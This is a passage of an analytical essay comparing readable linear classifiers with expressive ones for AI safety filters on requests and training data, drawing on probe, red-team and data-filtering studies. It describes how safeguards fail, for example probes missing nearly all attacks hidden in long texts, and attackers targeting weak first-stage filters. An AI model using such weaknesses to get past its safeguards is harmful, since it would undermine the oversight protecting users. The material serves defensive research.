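where p is the chance that reading finds a serious fault that testing would have missed, D is the damage that the fault would do, and L is the extra loss from the readable filter's errors over the same period. The rule assumes that the expressive filter would have had the same fault and that nobody would have noticed it.

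Suppose the filter handles 100 million requests before the developer replaces it, so L is 2.5 million units. About 10,000 of the requests are harmful, and the expressive filter would normally stop 9,000 of them. Even if a fault made it stop none, D would be 9 million units, and p would have to exceed 28% for the benefit of readability to outweigh L, which is a high threshold for a fault that testing is assumed to have missed.

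The case for readability would be much stronger if the accuracy gap were smaller or if attackers exploited a fault. If L were a tenth as large, p would need to exceed only about 3%. If people learned of a phrase that switched the filter off and sent ten times as many harmful requests as before, D would rise to about 99 million units, and a p of about 2.5% would be enough even with the original accuracy gap. The argument for readability is therefore stronger for faults that attackers can find and share than for faults that only raise the ordinary miss rate.

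The compromise suggested by the pneumonia project is to inspect a readable model but deploy an expressive one. This would avoid most of L but also lower p.

Work in decision theory supports this way of valuing interpretability. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value an explanation by how much it improves the decisions of the person who receives it. They prove that an explanation computed from a case's features and the model's prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both and knows how they relate to the truth. Such explanations can help real people only because people don't extract everything from the information they have. A filter's coefficients can add information, since nobody can infer all of them from one request. Reading them is useful because testers can run only a tiny fraction of possible texts through the filter; a tester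 who could run every text would not need the coefficients.

Nobody knows p for safety filters in general. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of people making decisions with AI assistance, which found that explanations did not significantly improve the decisions. This is some reason for doubt, but a person using an AI's advice has a different task from an engineer searching a filter for faults.

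Hullman's *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* describes a closer test, in which auditors use labelled SAE features to try to work out whether a model's training data was toxic. The researchers must tell the auditors in advance how common toxic training is and how they will score the answers, because otherwise a poor result could mean that the auditors were pursuing a different goal. In a similar experiment on filters, researchers would plant faults in some of the filters, give half the auditors the coefficients, and compare how many faults each group found after the usual tests.

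### What it takes to trust an error rate

The calculation is useful only if the error rates hold for real traffic, and measuring such rates takes a lot of work.

The test data should come from different sources than the training data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) found that a linear probe for malicious prompts scored an AUC of 0.997 on new examples from its training sources, but 0.912 when each source in turn was held out of training.

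The harmless examples also need to be difficult, since almost any filter can tell a request for malware from a request for a recipe. Kramár and colleagues used requests that cybersecurity experts had selected and labelled, such as one asking how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax exploited a software vulnerability. They also generated conversations that move towards hacking over several turns, as an attack might, but never become malicious.

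Developers should set thresholds on separate data, because a threshold tuned to the test set makes the filter look better than it is. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs partly on ordinary prompts unrelated to coding, then tested on coding prompts. They kept existing jailbreaks, tricks for getting around a model's safeguards, out of the training data and the data for setting thresholds. They also trained each kind of probe from 100 random starting points and picked one without looking at the test results. The probe that did best on the test set was often much better than the one they picked, so a developer who chose after seeing the results could report misleadingly low errors.

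Fixed test sets are not enough, because attackers adapt to safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could account for this. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated level. In the example, experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and a red team, people whose job is to defeat the safeguards, tries to get the chatbot to fulfil them. The developer records how the number of requests each red-team member gets fulfilled changes with time spent. A quantitative model then uses these curves, along with estimates of how long a novice would persist, to calculate the expected harm from releasing the chatbot.

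The developer does not release the chatbot if this estimate exceeds the threshold. After release, the red team keeps working with new jailbreaks from social media and black markets, and the developer must strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before the estimate reaches the threshold. None of the claims in Clymer and colleagues' outline concerns how the classifiers produce their outputs. The argument depends on the red team being more skilled than the attackers it represents, and on the harmful requests being representative.

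Missed harms are hard to find by monitoring live traffic. In the invented illustration, one in every 33,000 requests that the linear filter passes is harmful, compared with one in about 99,000 for the expressive filter. Reviewers who read 10,000 randomly chosen passed requests from either filter would probably find no misses. False positives are much easier to study because they make up nearly all of the flagged requests. Developers therefore rely on red teams, reports from outsiders and rewards for jailbreaks to find the misses.

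People outside the company face further obstacles. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that third parties gather or assess the evidence and that developers repeat the assessment regularly. But GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work, and calls for shared benchmarks and published false positive rates on benign prompts. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) adds that few benchmarks cover multiple languages or media other than text. Some companies' interfaces also withhold the probability scores that outsiders need to calculate certain error measures. Outsiders who can neither read a filter nor measure its errors have to rely on the developer's claims about how it works and how often it fails.

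### Harms with few examples

The main objection to judging filters by their errors is that tests need labelled examples of the failure people fear. There may be only a few dozen for a rare harm and none for a new one. Suppose a filter catches all 30 known examples of some harm. Its true miss rate could still be almost 10%, since a filter that misses 9.5% of such requests has a 5% chance of catching 30 in a row (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). To lower that limit to 1%, the filter would have to catch about 300 examples without a miss, and the examples would have to be representative of what attackers will send.

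In other cases the examples exist but their labels are doubtful. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) discusses strategic deception, in which a model misleads people on purpose. Earlier test cases contain behaviour that looks deceptive, but it is not always clear that the model meant to deceive anyone.

Gerard Boxo makes this a general objection in *gerard boxo's shortform*. Some researchers advocate using a model's activations for safety without first understanding them, for example by training a linear probe on a few examples of deception. Boxo argues that this only postpones the work of understanding until someone has to validate the probe, because labeling the test cases may require knowing what is happening inside the model. If the researcher prompts a model to lie, the probe may respond to signs of the prompt instead of to deception. Testing on a model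 trained to deceive would require evidence that it deceives for the intended reasons. Its answers might also differ from a normal model's in length or style, and the probe could respond to that difference instead.

This objection applies to linear and expressive probes alike, since a linear probe's short formula does not supply the missing labels. It is also limited to things that people cannot judge from the text alone, and Boxo considers probes reasonable for detecting jailbreaks. Most filters on requests and training data look for content that an expert can recognize in the text. One commenter replied to Boxo that researchers who study a model's internal mechanisms also need evidence from its behaviour to support their findings, so understanding those mechanisms would not remove the need for validation.

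An engineer can read a linear filter's coefficients without any labelled examples, which a defender of linear filters might count as an advantage. But the engineer still has to know what a fault looks like, and anyone who knows that could also have written a test for it. The asthma rule seemed wrong only to people who knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and a negative coefficient for "sarin" is alarming only to someone who knows what sarin is.

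A short list of named features helps engineers catch mistakes they might not have thought to test for, because it is easier to recognize a mistake on a list than to imagine it in advance. This advantage is much smaller for a linear probe on activations. It also shrinks for new harms, which tests handle worst. If a toxin's name never appeared in the training data, a word-based linear filter has no coefficient for it, so an engineer reading the list would have to notice that the word was missing.

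## What expressive classifiers gain when filtering requests

Several research teams have measured how many more mistakes a readable filter makes than an expressive one when filtering requests, mostly by comparing linear probes with larger probes and with language models used as judges. Some found almost no gap, but in one case a linear probe missed 99% of one kind of attack.

### Requests for help with cyberattacks

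Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found the widest gap. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, and compared them with Gemini models prompted to judge the same text. They had only 3,175 training examples, none very long.

The test had nine parts. Four contained harmless text: ordinary short requests, ordinary long texts that were mostly computer code, single requests about legitimate cybersecurity, and whole conversations about legitimate cybersecurity. These long texts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, the length of several novels. The other five parts contained attacks: short requests, requests inside long texts, conversations, known jailbreaks, and prompts that a language model had written to test the filters.

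To compare filters by a single number, the researchers took a weighted average of the nine error rates, e₁ to e₉:

total error = (w₁e₁ + … + w₉e₉) / (w₁ + … + w₉)

The weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary text, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on legitimate cybersecurity text.

| | Linear, mean | Linear, moving average | Attention | Attention with windows | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
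|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless text flagged** | | | | | |
| Ordinary short requests | 1.05% | 1.01% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long texts | 0.5% | 13.55% | 0.0% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Cybersecurity requests | 11.41% | 16.78% | 10.07% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Cybersecurity conversations | 8.20% | 75.41% | 3.28% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | | |
| Short requests | 13.69% | 11.37% | 9.98% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
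| Inside long texts | 99.13% | 1.73% | 87.88% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Conversations | 63.32% | 5.41% | 35.91% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.95% | 2.40% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Model-written prompts | 47.56% | 14.15% | 43.39% | 42.46% | 20.65% |
| **Total error** | 6.18% | 8.63% | 3.53% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The two linear probes differ only in how they combine token scores into one score for the whole text. Both attention probes first pass the activations through a small MLP. Kramár and colleagues selected the version with windows for further tests.

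The selected probe (2.64%) and Flash (2.04%) had clearly lower total error than the linear probe that averages over the text (6.18%). Luck in training does not explain this, because choosing the best of each design's 100 probes on separate data lowered the error by only 0.8 percentage points on average, while the typical averaging linear probe was 3.9 points worse than the typical probe of the best design. In simulated repeats of the whole selection process, the selected design beat both linear designs every time.

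The ranking of the selected probe and Flash is less certain. A developer can move a probe's threshold, but Flash's output was only yes or no. When the researchers reduced the weight on misses to a fifth and chose new thresholds, the selected probe's total error was 0.88% and Flash's was 1.32%.

The published totals match the nine rates only if each miss rate has a weight of 2, not the stated 5. Corrected to a weight of 5, the totals would be about 12.3% for the averaging linear probe, 4.2% for the selected probe and 3.1% for Flash. The expressive filters do better with either weight, but the individual rates show more clearly than the totals where they gain.

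The gain is moderate on short requests. The averaging linear probe missed 13.69% of attacks and raised false alarms on 1.05% of ordinary requests, while the selected probe missed 8.58% and raised false alarms on 0.7%. When attacks were inside long texts, the averaging probe missed 99.13% of them and the selected probe missed 3.03%.

### How a probe combines its scores

Most of that last difference comes from pooling, the step that combines thousands of token scores into one. If a probe averages over 900,000 tokens, a 50-token harmful request makes up only 1/18,000 of the average, and changing the probe's coefficients can't do much about this.

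The other linear probe keeps a running score, m, as it moves through the text. At token j, where the linear formula gives the score sⱼ, it computes

mⱼ = 0.5·sⱼ + 0.5·mⱼ₋₁

and the highest value of m anywhere becomes the score of the text. The latest four tokens make up 15/16 of each running score, so a harmful passage has nearly the same effect in a long text as in a short one. This reduced the misses on long texts from 99.13% to 1.73%. The researchers trained the coefficients in the same way as before and changed only the pooling, so the probe still has one fixed coefficient per activation.

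The change made false alarms more likely on long texts, because each token is another chance for a false peak. If each token has a one-in-a-million chance of producing one, a request of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, while a text of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance. In the experiment, the moving average raised the false alarm rate on ordinary long texts from 0.5% to 13.55%. It also flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations about cybersecurity.

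Whether the moving average improves on the plain average depends on how much false alarms matter relative to misses. Its published total error is higher, at 8.63% against 6.18%. With the stated weight of 5 for misses, its error would be lower, at about 8.5% against 12.3%.

Making the classifier more expressive did not solve the problem of long texts either. The attention probe without windows has an MLP and learns which tokens to emphasize, but it missed 87.88% of the attacks in long texts. If it weights each of ten harmful tokens 400 times as heavily as a harmless one, those ten get about 80% of the total weight in a text of 1,000 tokens, but less than half a percent in a text of 900,000.

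Kramár and colleagues found two ways to reduce the share of attacks that the attention probe missed in long texts. Training the probe on long texts lowered that share to 1.34% but made training 22 times as expensive. The probe they selected instead takes weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3.03% of the attacks in long texts and flagged 1.23% of ordinary long texts.

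The last figure is the study's best evidence for expressive probes. The moving-average linear probe caught about as many attacks in long texts as the expressive probe, but raised eleven times as many false alarms on ordinary long texts. The comparison is imperfect because the linear probe in effect had a much lower threshold for flagging text, since it also caught far more of the attacks in conversations and model-written prompts. The main results include no linear probe with the same ten-token windows, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the windows and how much from the MLP and the attention weights.

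The linear probes may also have been badly trained. On twelve public datasets about subjects such as ethics, truthfulness and the news, the team's linear probes had a median AUC of 0.814, while a logistic regression from earlier work reached 0.944. The researchers attributed the difference to training settings they had tuned for probes with at least ten times as many parameters. Attention probes reached 0.975, so their lead over linear probes on these datasets shrinks from 16 points to three when the linear probe is trained well. If the same settings also weakened the linear probes for cyberattacks, the true gap there is smaller than the measured one.

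### A smaller gap on ordinary prompts

Oldfield and colleagues found much less to gain. They used WildGuardMix, a public collection of prompts labelled harmful or harmless, many of them written to deceive a filter. It has about 86,800 prompts for training and 1,725 for testing. On the activations of four language models, they compared a linear probe with MLPs and with their own polynomial classifier, which adds products of activations to the linear score. They gave the MLP and the polynomial nearly the same number of parameters and trained each five times. These are the average F1 scores on the test prompts:

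| Monitored model | Linear | MLP | Polynomial | Polynomial's gain over linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 | 0.04 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 | 1.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 | 1.24 |

On Qwen3, the MLP did slightly worse than the linear probe, and the polynomial did barely better. The choice of monitored model mattered more than the choice of classifier. The linear probe on Gemma beat every classifier on Llama by more than three points.

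When a filter makes as many false alarms as misses, its F1 equals its recall. In that case, replacing Gemma's linear probe with the polynomial would lower the miss rate from about 12% to 11%. One point of F1 on this test amounts to perhaps one or two dozen prompts, so a different sample of prompts could change or reverse some of the smaller gaps.

On Qwen3, the polynomial's advantage over the linear probe also shrank from 1.85 points on the validation prompts to 0.04 on the test prompts. The researchers had set aside the validation prompts at random from the training collection, and an expressive classifier can pick up patterns that hold in one collection but fail in the next. On Gemma and gpt-oss-20b, however, the advantage was larger on the test prompts than on the validation prompts.

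The full polynomial's advantage over the linear probe is larger for some kinds of harm than it is on average. On Gemma, in a different layer from the one in the table, the polynomial was almost ten percentage points more accurate both on prompts about individuals' private information and on prompts about stereotypes and discrimination. A developer who worries mainly about one of these harms therefore has more reason to use the expressive classifier than one who worries about harmful prompts in general.

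### Why the results differ

Oldfield and colleagues averaged the activations over each prompt before giving them to any classifier, so all the classifiers started from the same list of numbers and none could gain by pooling better. Their comparison therefore isolates the effect of a more expressive formula. The Google DeepMind study compares complete filters, so the gap it reports includes the effect of pooling, and averaging works very badly on its longest texts.

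The linear probes also had better conditions on WildGuardMix than in the Google DeepMind study. They had about 22 times as many training examples, and the researchers tuned them with a standard program for logistic regression. The test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, whereas every Google DeepMind test set differed from the training data in some way.

If distribution shift partly explains the gap, the gap should widen when the WildGuardMix classifiers are tested on prompts from another source. Oldfield and colleagues tried this with Gemma. On ToxicChat, a set of 5,083 real user prompts of which about 7% are toxic, the linear probe had an F1 score of 46.27, an MLP 52.97 and the polynomial 57.66. The linear probe flagged 12.5% of the harmless prompts and the polynomial 8.0%, so the polynomial would avoid about 450 wrongful refusals per 10,000 harmless prompts.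 The polynomial also caught slightly more of the toxic prompts, 82% compared with 79%.

The gain is much larger than on WildGuardMix, but some of it may reflect a disagreement over labels. The researchers read a few of the "harmless" prompts that their classifiers had flagged and thought the flags were reasonable. On a third dataset, from OpenAI, the gain in F1 was under three points, and all the classifiers flagged about a third of the text labelled harmless. Distribution shift can increase the value of an expressive classifier, but not by a predictable amount.

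The two studies also had different results for judges. In the Google DeepMind tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest total error of any filter. On WildGuardMix, a linear probe on Gemma scored an F1 of 86.86, about the same as GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, at 86.63. The probe also scored higher than four other language models, two of them built as safety filters. It had learned WildGuardMix's standard of harm from tens of thousands of examples, while the judges had only a general instruction. Judges are likely to have the greatest advantage where a developer has few examples or the requests keep changing.

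### Words, activations and the size of the classifier

All of these linear probes read activations. A filter that reads words, the kind whose coefficients have names, does much worse.

In their study of high-stakes conversations, McKenzie and colleagues compared an attention probe with several baseline classifiers built on word counts. They trained their filters on about 8,000 artificial examples and tested them on six datasets from other sources, including medical notes and conversations about mental health. The best word-count classifier performed far worse than the attention probe, even though the researchers had removed training examples in which a single word revealed the answer.

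Once the filter read activations, extra complexity added little. The researchers tried six ways of pooling, including the average, the highest single token, the last token and an attention probe without an MLP. The attention probe did best on the development data, but only slightly better than a plain average, which did best when there was little training data. Taking the highest token helps to find a short attack in a long text, but it worked less well here because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. The best pooling method therefore varies with the harm, and averaging can work well even though it did poorly on long cyberattack texts.

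Better data helped more than a larger probe did. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the deployment setting noticeably improved the probes, and with more examples they outperformed a judge based on a 70-billion-parameter model. A developer with a small budget might therefore gain more from labelling some real traffic than from replacing a linear probe with a larger one.

Using activations and attention weights did not eliminate the kind of mistake people associate with word lists. The attention probe rated a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, and deleting the word "emergency" changed the rating.

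Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic studied size more directly in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They used about 70,000 artificial prompts to train filters for requests about biological weapons, and compared linear probes on a large model's activations with separate classifiers built from smaller models of the same family. They measured how many harmful prompts each filter caught at false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%.

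| Filter | Computation, as a share of the monitored model's | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over the text | about 0.1% | below the smallest separate model, which costs 0.6% |
| Linear probe, moving average | about 0.1% | between separate models that cost 2% and 9% |
| Last layer retrained | about 4% | close to a separate model that costs 25% |

(The costs of the probes and of the retrained layer are illustrative, because the company keeps the real ones secret.)

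Two linear probes again performed very differently depending on how they pooled. But the retrained layer, an expressive classifier, did better than either, so the readable formula was somewhat less accurate in this test. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers was not clearly better than retraining one. A suggested reason the classifier generalizes well is that it starts from a larger model. If so, the quality of the activations matters most, and a modest classifier is enough to use them.

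### How good a linear probe can be

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues improved a linear probe by changing how they trained it. The probe uses all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 instead of one, and it must classify an answer while the model is still generating it.

This creates a difficulty with the labels. Each label covers a whole exchange, but a harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences. Ordinary training would push the probe to rate those sentences as harmful, although the same words also open harmless answers. The researchers therefore weighted the training error at each token t by

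wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

where zₜ is the probe's score averaged over the latest 16 tokens. Tokens with low scores hardly count, so the probe can rate a harmless opening as harmless at no cost. In an answer that stays harmless throughout, a high score anywhere counts heavily, as it should when a single alarm can stop the answer. The averaging keeps one odd token from setting off the alarm. Probes trained without either change let through the most attacks, each change helped by itself, and the two together worked best.

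The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-team members had tried to obtain dangerous information, mostly about chemical and biological weapons. They set every filter's threshold to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of user conversations. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the best linear probe. It did better than a classifier built from a very small language model and almost as well as one built from Claude Haiku 4.5, which is about three times the size. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the language models did.

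This is far from the 99% miss rate on long cyberattack texts. The exchanges were at most 20,000 tokens long, and the researchers had designed both the training and the pooling for a linear probe. The result suggests that poor design rather than the linear formula caused most of the worst failures in the other studies. It does not show how the probe would have compared with an attention probe trained equally carefully.

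### When there are few harmful examples

Studies with thousands of harmful examples provide little evidence about harms that have only a handful. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) tested linear probes, attention probes and other designs with only a few positive examples. The tasks were detecting spam in emails and dishonest answers from a language model.

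With one to ten positive examples, adding every available negative example worked better than using equal numbers of each. For the five best designs, this raised the average AUC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the benefit almost vanished. Doubling the positive set with examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling it with real ones, but using them to make the set ten or twenty times larger made the probes worse, perhaps because the probes learned the style of the artificial text.

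Spam is an easy concept for a large model, and neither task involves harmful requests, so a new kind of attack could be harder to learn. But the results agree with those of McKenzie and colleagues, whose simplest probe did best with the least data. An expressive probe can fit a few examples by chance in more ways, which weakens the case for using it on the rare harms that developers fear most.

### Cheap filters first

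A cascade, in which an expensive classifier checks only what a cheap one cannot settle, saves most of the expensive one's cost. If the cheap classifier costs c₁ per request, the expensive one costs c₂, and a fraction f of requests goes on to the expensive one, the average cost is

c₁ + f·c₂

A linear probe makes c₁, the compute used by the first classifier, almost zero. In Anthropic's system for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, so the cascade uses about an eighteenth of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything.

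Cunningham and colleagues compared this system with three earlier ones. They asked red-team members to find ways around each system's filters and counted the high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per million red-team queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
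| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then a language model | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The system with the linear probe uses about a fortieth of the compute of the single classifier for the whole exchange, partly because it uses a newer language model that needs less compute. The vulnerability figures are less reliable, because the last three systems had only two, five and one vulnerabilities. These counts don't suggest that putting a linear probe first made the system easier to break, but they are too small to show that it made the system safer. The refusal rate of the system with the probe was slightly higher than that of the two systems before it.

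The Google DeepMind cascade instead uses two thresholds. Its probe allows requests that score below the lower one, flags those that score above the upper one, and passes the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. By sending less than a tenth of requests to Flash, Kramár and colleagues got a lower total error than with Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

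A cascade can be more accurate than its best member if the members make different mistakes. Anthropic's researchers found that the probe's scores agreed less with a language model's scores than two language models' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than combining two language models. McKenzie and colleagues saw the same effect even with a judge that was weaker than their probe. They sent the judge the cases with probe scores closest to the middle of the range and averaged the two scores. With a retrained 8-billion-parameter model as the judge, sending it 40% of the cases worked as well as using it for all of them. Adding the probe to their strongest judge lowered the cost but did not improve accuracy.

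A single expressive classifier can also work as a cascade. The polynomial classifier of Oldfield and colleagues computes its linear score first and adds the products of activations only if that score is uncertain. Run this way, it often matched the full polynomial's accuracy while using only slightly more parameters per prompt, on average, than the linear probe, since most prompts were easy.

The first classifier still limits what a cascade can catch. If a probe forwards 95% of harmful requests to the judge and the judge catches 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. Improving the judge cannot raise this above 95%. Cunningham and colleagues warned in their 2025 study of cheap monitors that attackers might concentrate on the weaker first classifier. Their own cascade reduced costs more than tenfold with no significant loss of performance, but they tested it only on attacks people had designed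 against other filters.

The cascade only partly combines accuracy with readability. In Anthropic's version, a linear formula alone clears about 94.5% of exchanges, but the language model contributes to every refusal, including the mistaken ones that a user would most want explained.

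## What expressive classifiers gain when filtering training data

A filter on training data doesn't block users' requests, so wrongly removing a document usually matters little. Letting a dangerous document through can do more lasting damage, because developers have no reliable way to make a model forget what it has learned. Developers therefore tend to set these filters to remove too much. Missed documents matter most for models that anyone can download, since whoever downloads one can switch off every filter on its requests and answers. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The models resisted learning this material more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

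They can also use only a little compute on each document. The main training set in *Deep Ignorance* had 410 million documents, and training the 6.9-billion-parameter model took about 57 billion arithmetic operations per token. A judge with 70 billion parameters needs roughly 140 billion operations to read a token, so running it on every document would take about two and a half times as much compute as training. This proportion falls as the trained model grows. For a model a hundred times larger, the same judge would add about 2.5% to the training compute.

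### From a word list to a neural network

O'Brien and colleagues built their keyword list by using a large language model to extract technical terms from 15,231 papers containing knowledge relevant to biological threats. They kept only the 6,178 terms that had at least 40% of their occurrences in such papers.

A blocklist like this is a linear classifier in its simplest form. Every listed term has a coefficient of 1 and every other word has a coefficient of 0:

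score = x₁ + x₂ + … + x₆₁₇₈

The filter flags a document if its score is 2 or more. Anyone can read the whole list in a few hours, so the study also compares a readable filter with one in which a neural network, ModernBERT, makes the final decision.

On a test set of scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, the blocklist caught 98% of the target documents, but 42% of what it flagged was harmless. Adding web pages that the blocklist had already flagged raised the harmless share to 56%. ModernBERT was meant to recover these harmless documents. In the final stage of training, which used 89 million documents of higher average quality, the blocklist alone removed 9.36% of them, while the blocklist and ModernBERT together removed 4.96%, or about four million fewer documents.

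The researchers then trained a model on each version of the data and tested it with multiple-choice questions. Random guessing would score 25% on the biothreat questions.

| Filter | Biothreat questions answered correctly | General knowledge and language tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.66% | 56.05% |
| Blocklist alone | 29.90% | 55.53% |
| Blocklist, then ModernBERT | 30.50% | 57.37% |

The readable filter removed the dangerous knowledge as well as the neural network did. The neural network did slightly better on the general tests, but more than half of that advantage comes from a single test, guessing the last word of a passage, on which the unfiltered model also did poorly. Each row of the results reports only one model, so the difference could easily be chance. ModernBERT kept millions of harmless documents that the readable filter removed, but at this scale they seem to have made little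 difference to the model's performance.

### Choosing good text and finding harmful text

Another classifier had already filtered O'Brien and colleagues' web text for quality before they filtered it for dangerous content. The text came from DataComp-LM, a 2024 project that compared methods of choosing good training text. The best method was fastText, a linear classifier based on words, which beat methods that needed more compute.

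FastText learns a short list of numbers, e, for each word and often for each pair of neighbouring words. It averages these lists over a document of N items and applies a linear formula:

score = b + (1/N) · (w·e₁ + w·e₂ + … + w·e_N)

Each word's w·e is fixed, so an engineer can compute it once for the whole vocabulary and read the results as coefficients. The best-known comparison of training-data filters therefore favoured an interpretable filter for a while.

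The classifiers ranked differently on harmful text. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and compares fastText with several methods based on language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which judged each document against written rules, had the highest F1 score, 0.96. A much smaller language model, retrained on labelled examples, came second with 0.94. FastText scored lower than both, but took orders of magnitude less compute to run than even the small model.

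One possible reason for the reversal is that good writing shows in the vocabulary and phrasing throughout a document, while a dangerous document may differ from a textbook chapter only in how it combines the same terms. Neither project tested this explanation.

The F1 scores were also a poor guide to the filters' effect. Sonnet was too expensive to run on everything, so Chen and colleagues tried it as a second stage after the small model. This two-stage filter slightly raised the trained model's score on questions about weapons. Filtering with the small model alone lowered the score from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removes a third of the trained model's advantage over guessing, without a significant loss elsewhere. Adding a list of dangerous names to the small model did not consistently improve the results.

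Chen and colleagues suspect distribution shift. They had no labelled documents, so they measured F1 on text that Sonnet itself wrote in answer to harmless and harmful questions, and real web pages look different. They also suggest that examples convey a subtle definition of harm better than instructions do. Either way, a gap of 0.02 on artificial text was not a useful guide to which filter to deploy. FastText's lower score may be no better a guide, since they never trained a model on data that fastText had filtered.

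### Better features under a linear classifier

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford improved a filter substantially while keeping its classifier linear. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they removed medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to preserve neighbouring subjects such as biology. They filtered individual tokens because harmless documents often contain a few medical sentences. When they filtered whole documents, about half the tokens they removed were not medical.

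To label each token for training the classifier, the researchers used features from an existing sparse autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B. One language model described each feature, and another decided which descriptions were medical. After the researchers discarded features with unreliable descriptions, 600 medical features remained. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features were four or more standard deviations more active than usual. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens on which at least one medical feature was active, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not only "catheter".

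Running Gemma and its autoencoder over the whole training set would have taken far too much compute, so Rathi and Radford labelled a sample and trained a linear probe to reproduce the labels using less compute.

The probe needed good activations to read. An ordinary language model reads from left to right, so when it reaches "virus" it doesn't yet know whether the next words concern a patient or a laptop. The researchers trained two small models, one for each direction, and joined their activations:

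score = b + w₁·h₁ + w₂·h₂

Here h₁ contains the activations of the model that has processed the text up to the token, and h₂ contains those of the model that has processed it backwards from the end. This design was compared with ModernBERT-large and with a small network of a similar type. Each change in the table builds on the one above it.

| Model supplying the activations | F1 on test data |
|---|---|
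| ModernBERT-large, 395 million parameters | 0.812 |
| Small network trained on educational web text, 65 million | 0.834 |
| Two one-directional models, 61 million each | 0.880 |
| The same, with half their training text from medical papers | 0.877 |
| Larger version, 113 million | 0.885 |
| Largest version, 224 million | 0.894 |

The classifier is linear in every row, so the whole gain of 0.082 comes from better features. More than half of that gain came from replacing the small network with the pair of models that read in opposite directions. Medical training text helped slightly on the development data but not on the test data.

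Rathi and Radford also set each classifier to remove exactly 20% of tokens, trained models on the rest, and found that the classifiers with higher scores made better filters. Their test data was web text of the kind they were filtering, while Chen and colleagues used artificial documents.

Rathi and Radford used a linear probe for robustness. The alternative was to retrain the whole network on labels that contained systematic mistakes. A fully retrained network can learn those mistakes, along with any spurious correlation that predicts them, whereas a linear probe can only reweight what the network already computes. Rathi and Radford did not report a score for full retraining, so we cannot tell from their results how much accuracy they lost, if any, by using a linear probe.

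The researchers did not consider readability when they chose the probe, and it is hard to interpret. Its largest version takes 1,792 unnamed activations per token as input. The 600 SAE features did have names, so a filter that used them directly would have been easier to inspect. The researchers decided against one because of its cost and because earlier studies had found SAEs less accurate than simple probes at classification.

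### Making up for a weak classifier

A developer who prefers a readable but weaker filter can lower its threshold. In a made-up example, a filter at its usual threshold removes 90% of the harmful text and 2% of the harmless text. At a much lower threshold, it removes 99.9% of the harmful text and half of the harmless text. The change cuts the harmful text that reaches the model by a factor of 100 and the harmless text by about half. If the developer can collect twice as much text to begin with, the model still gets about as much harmless text as it did at the usual threshold.

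Rathi and Radford found that filtering more aggressively, by lowering the classifier's threshold, made models worse at everything, but as the models grew, it came closer to the ideal of poor medical knowledge and good general knowledge. They conclude that even bad classifiers can be effective filters if the developer has enough computing power. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because they varied the threshold of their best classifier. When they kept the threshold fixed and randomly corrupted the classifier's labels, a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective.

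The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* is more direct evidence. It worked with low precision and very high recall, but it also removed harmless text. A developer may not be able to spare that text in a specialized field, where most of the harmless documents resemble the harmful ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists offensive and defensive cybersecurity as a pair that filtering may be unable to separate.

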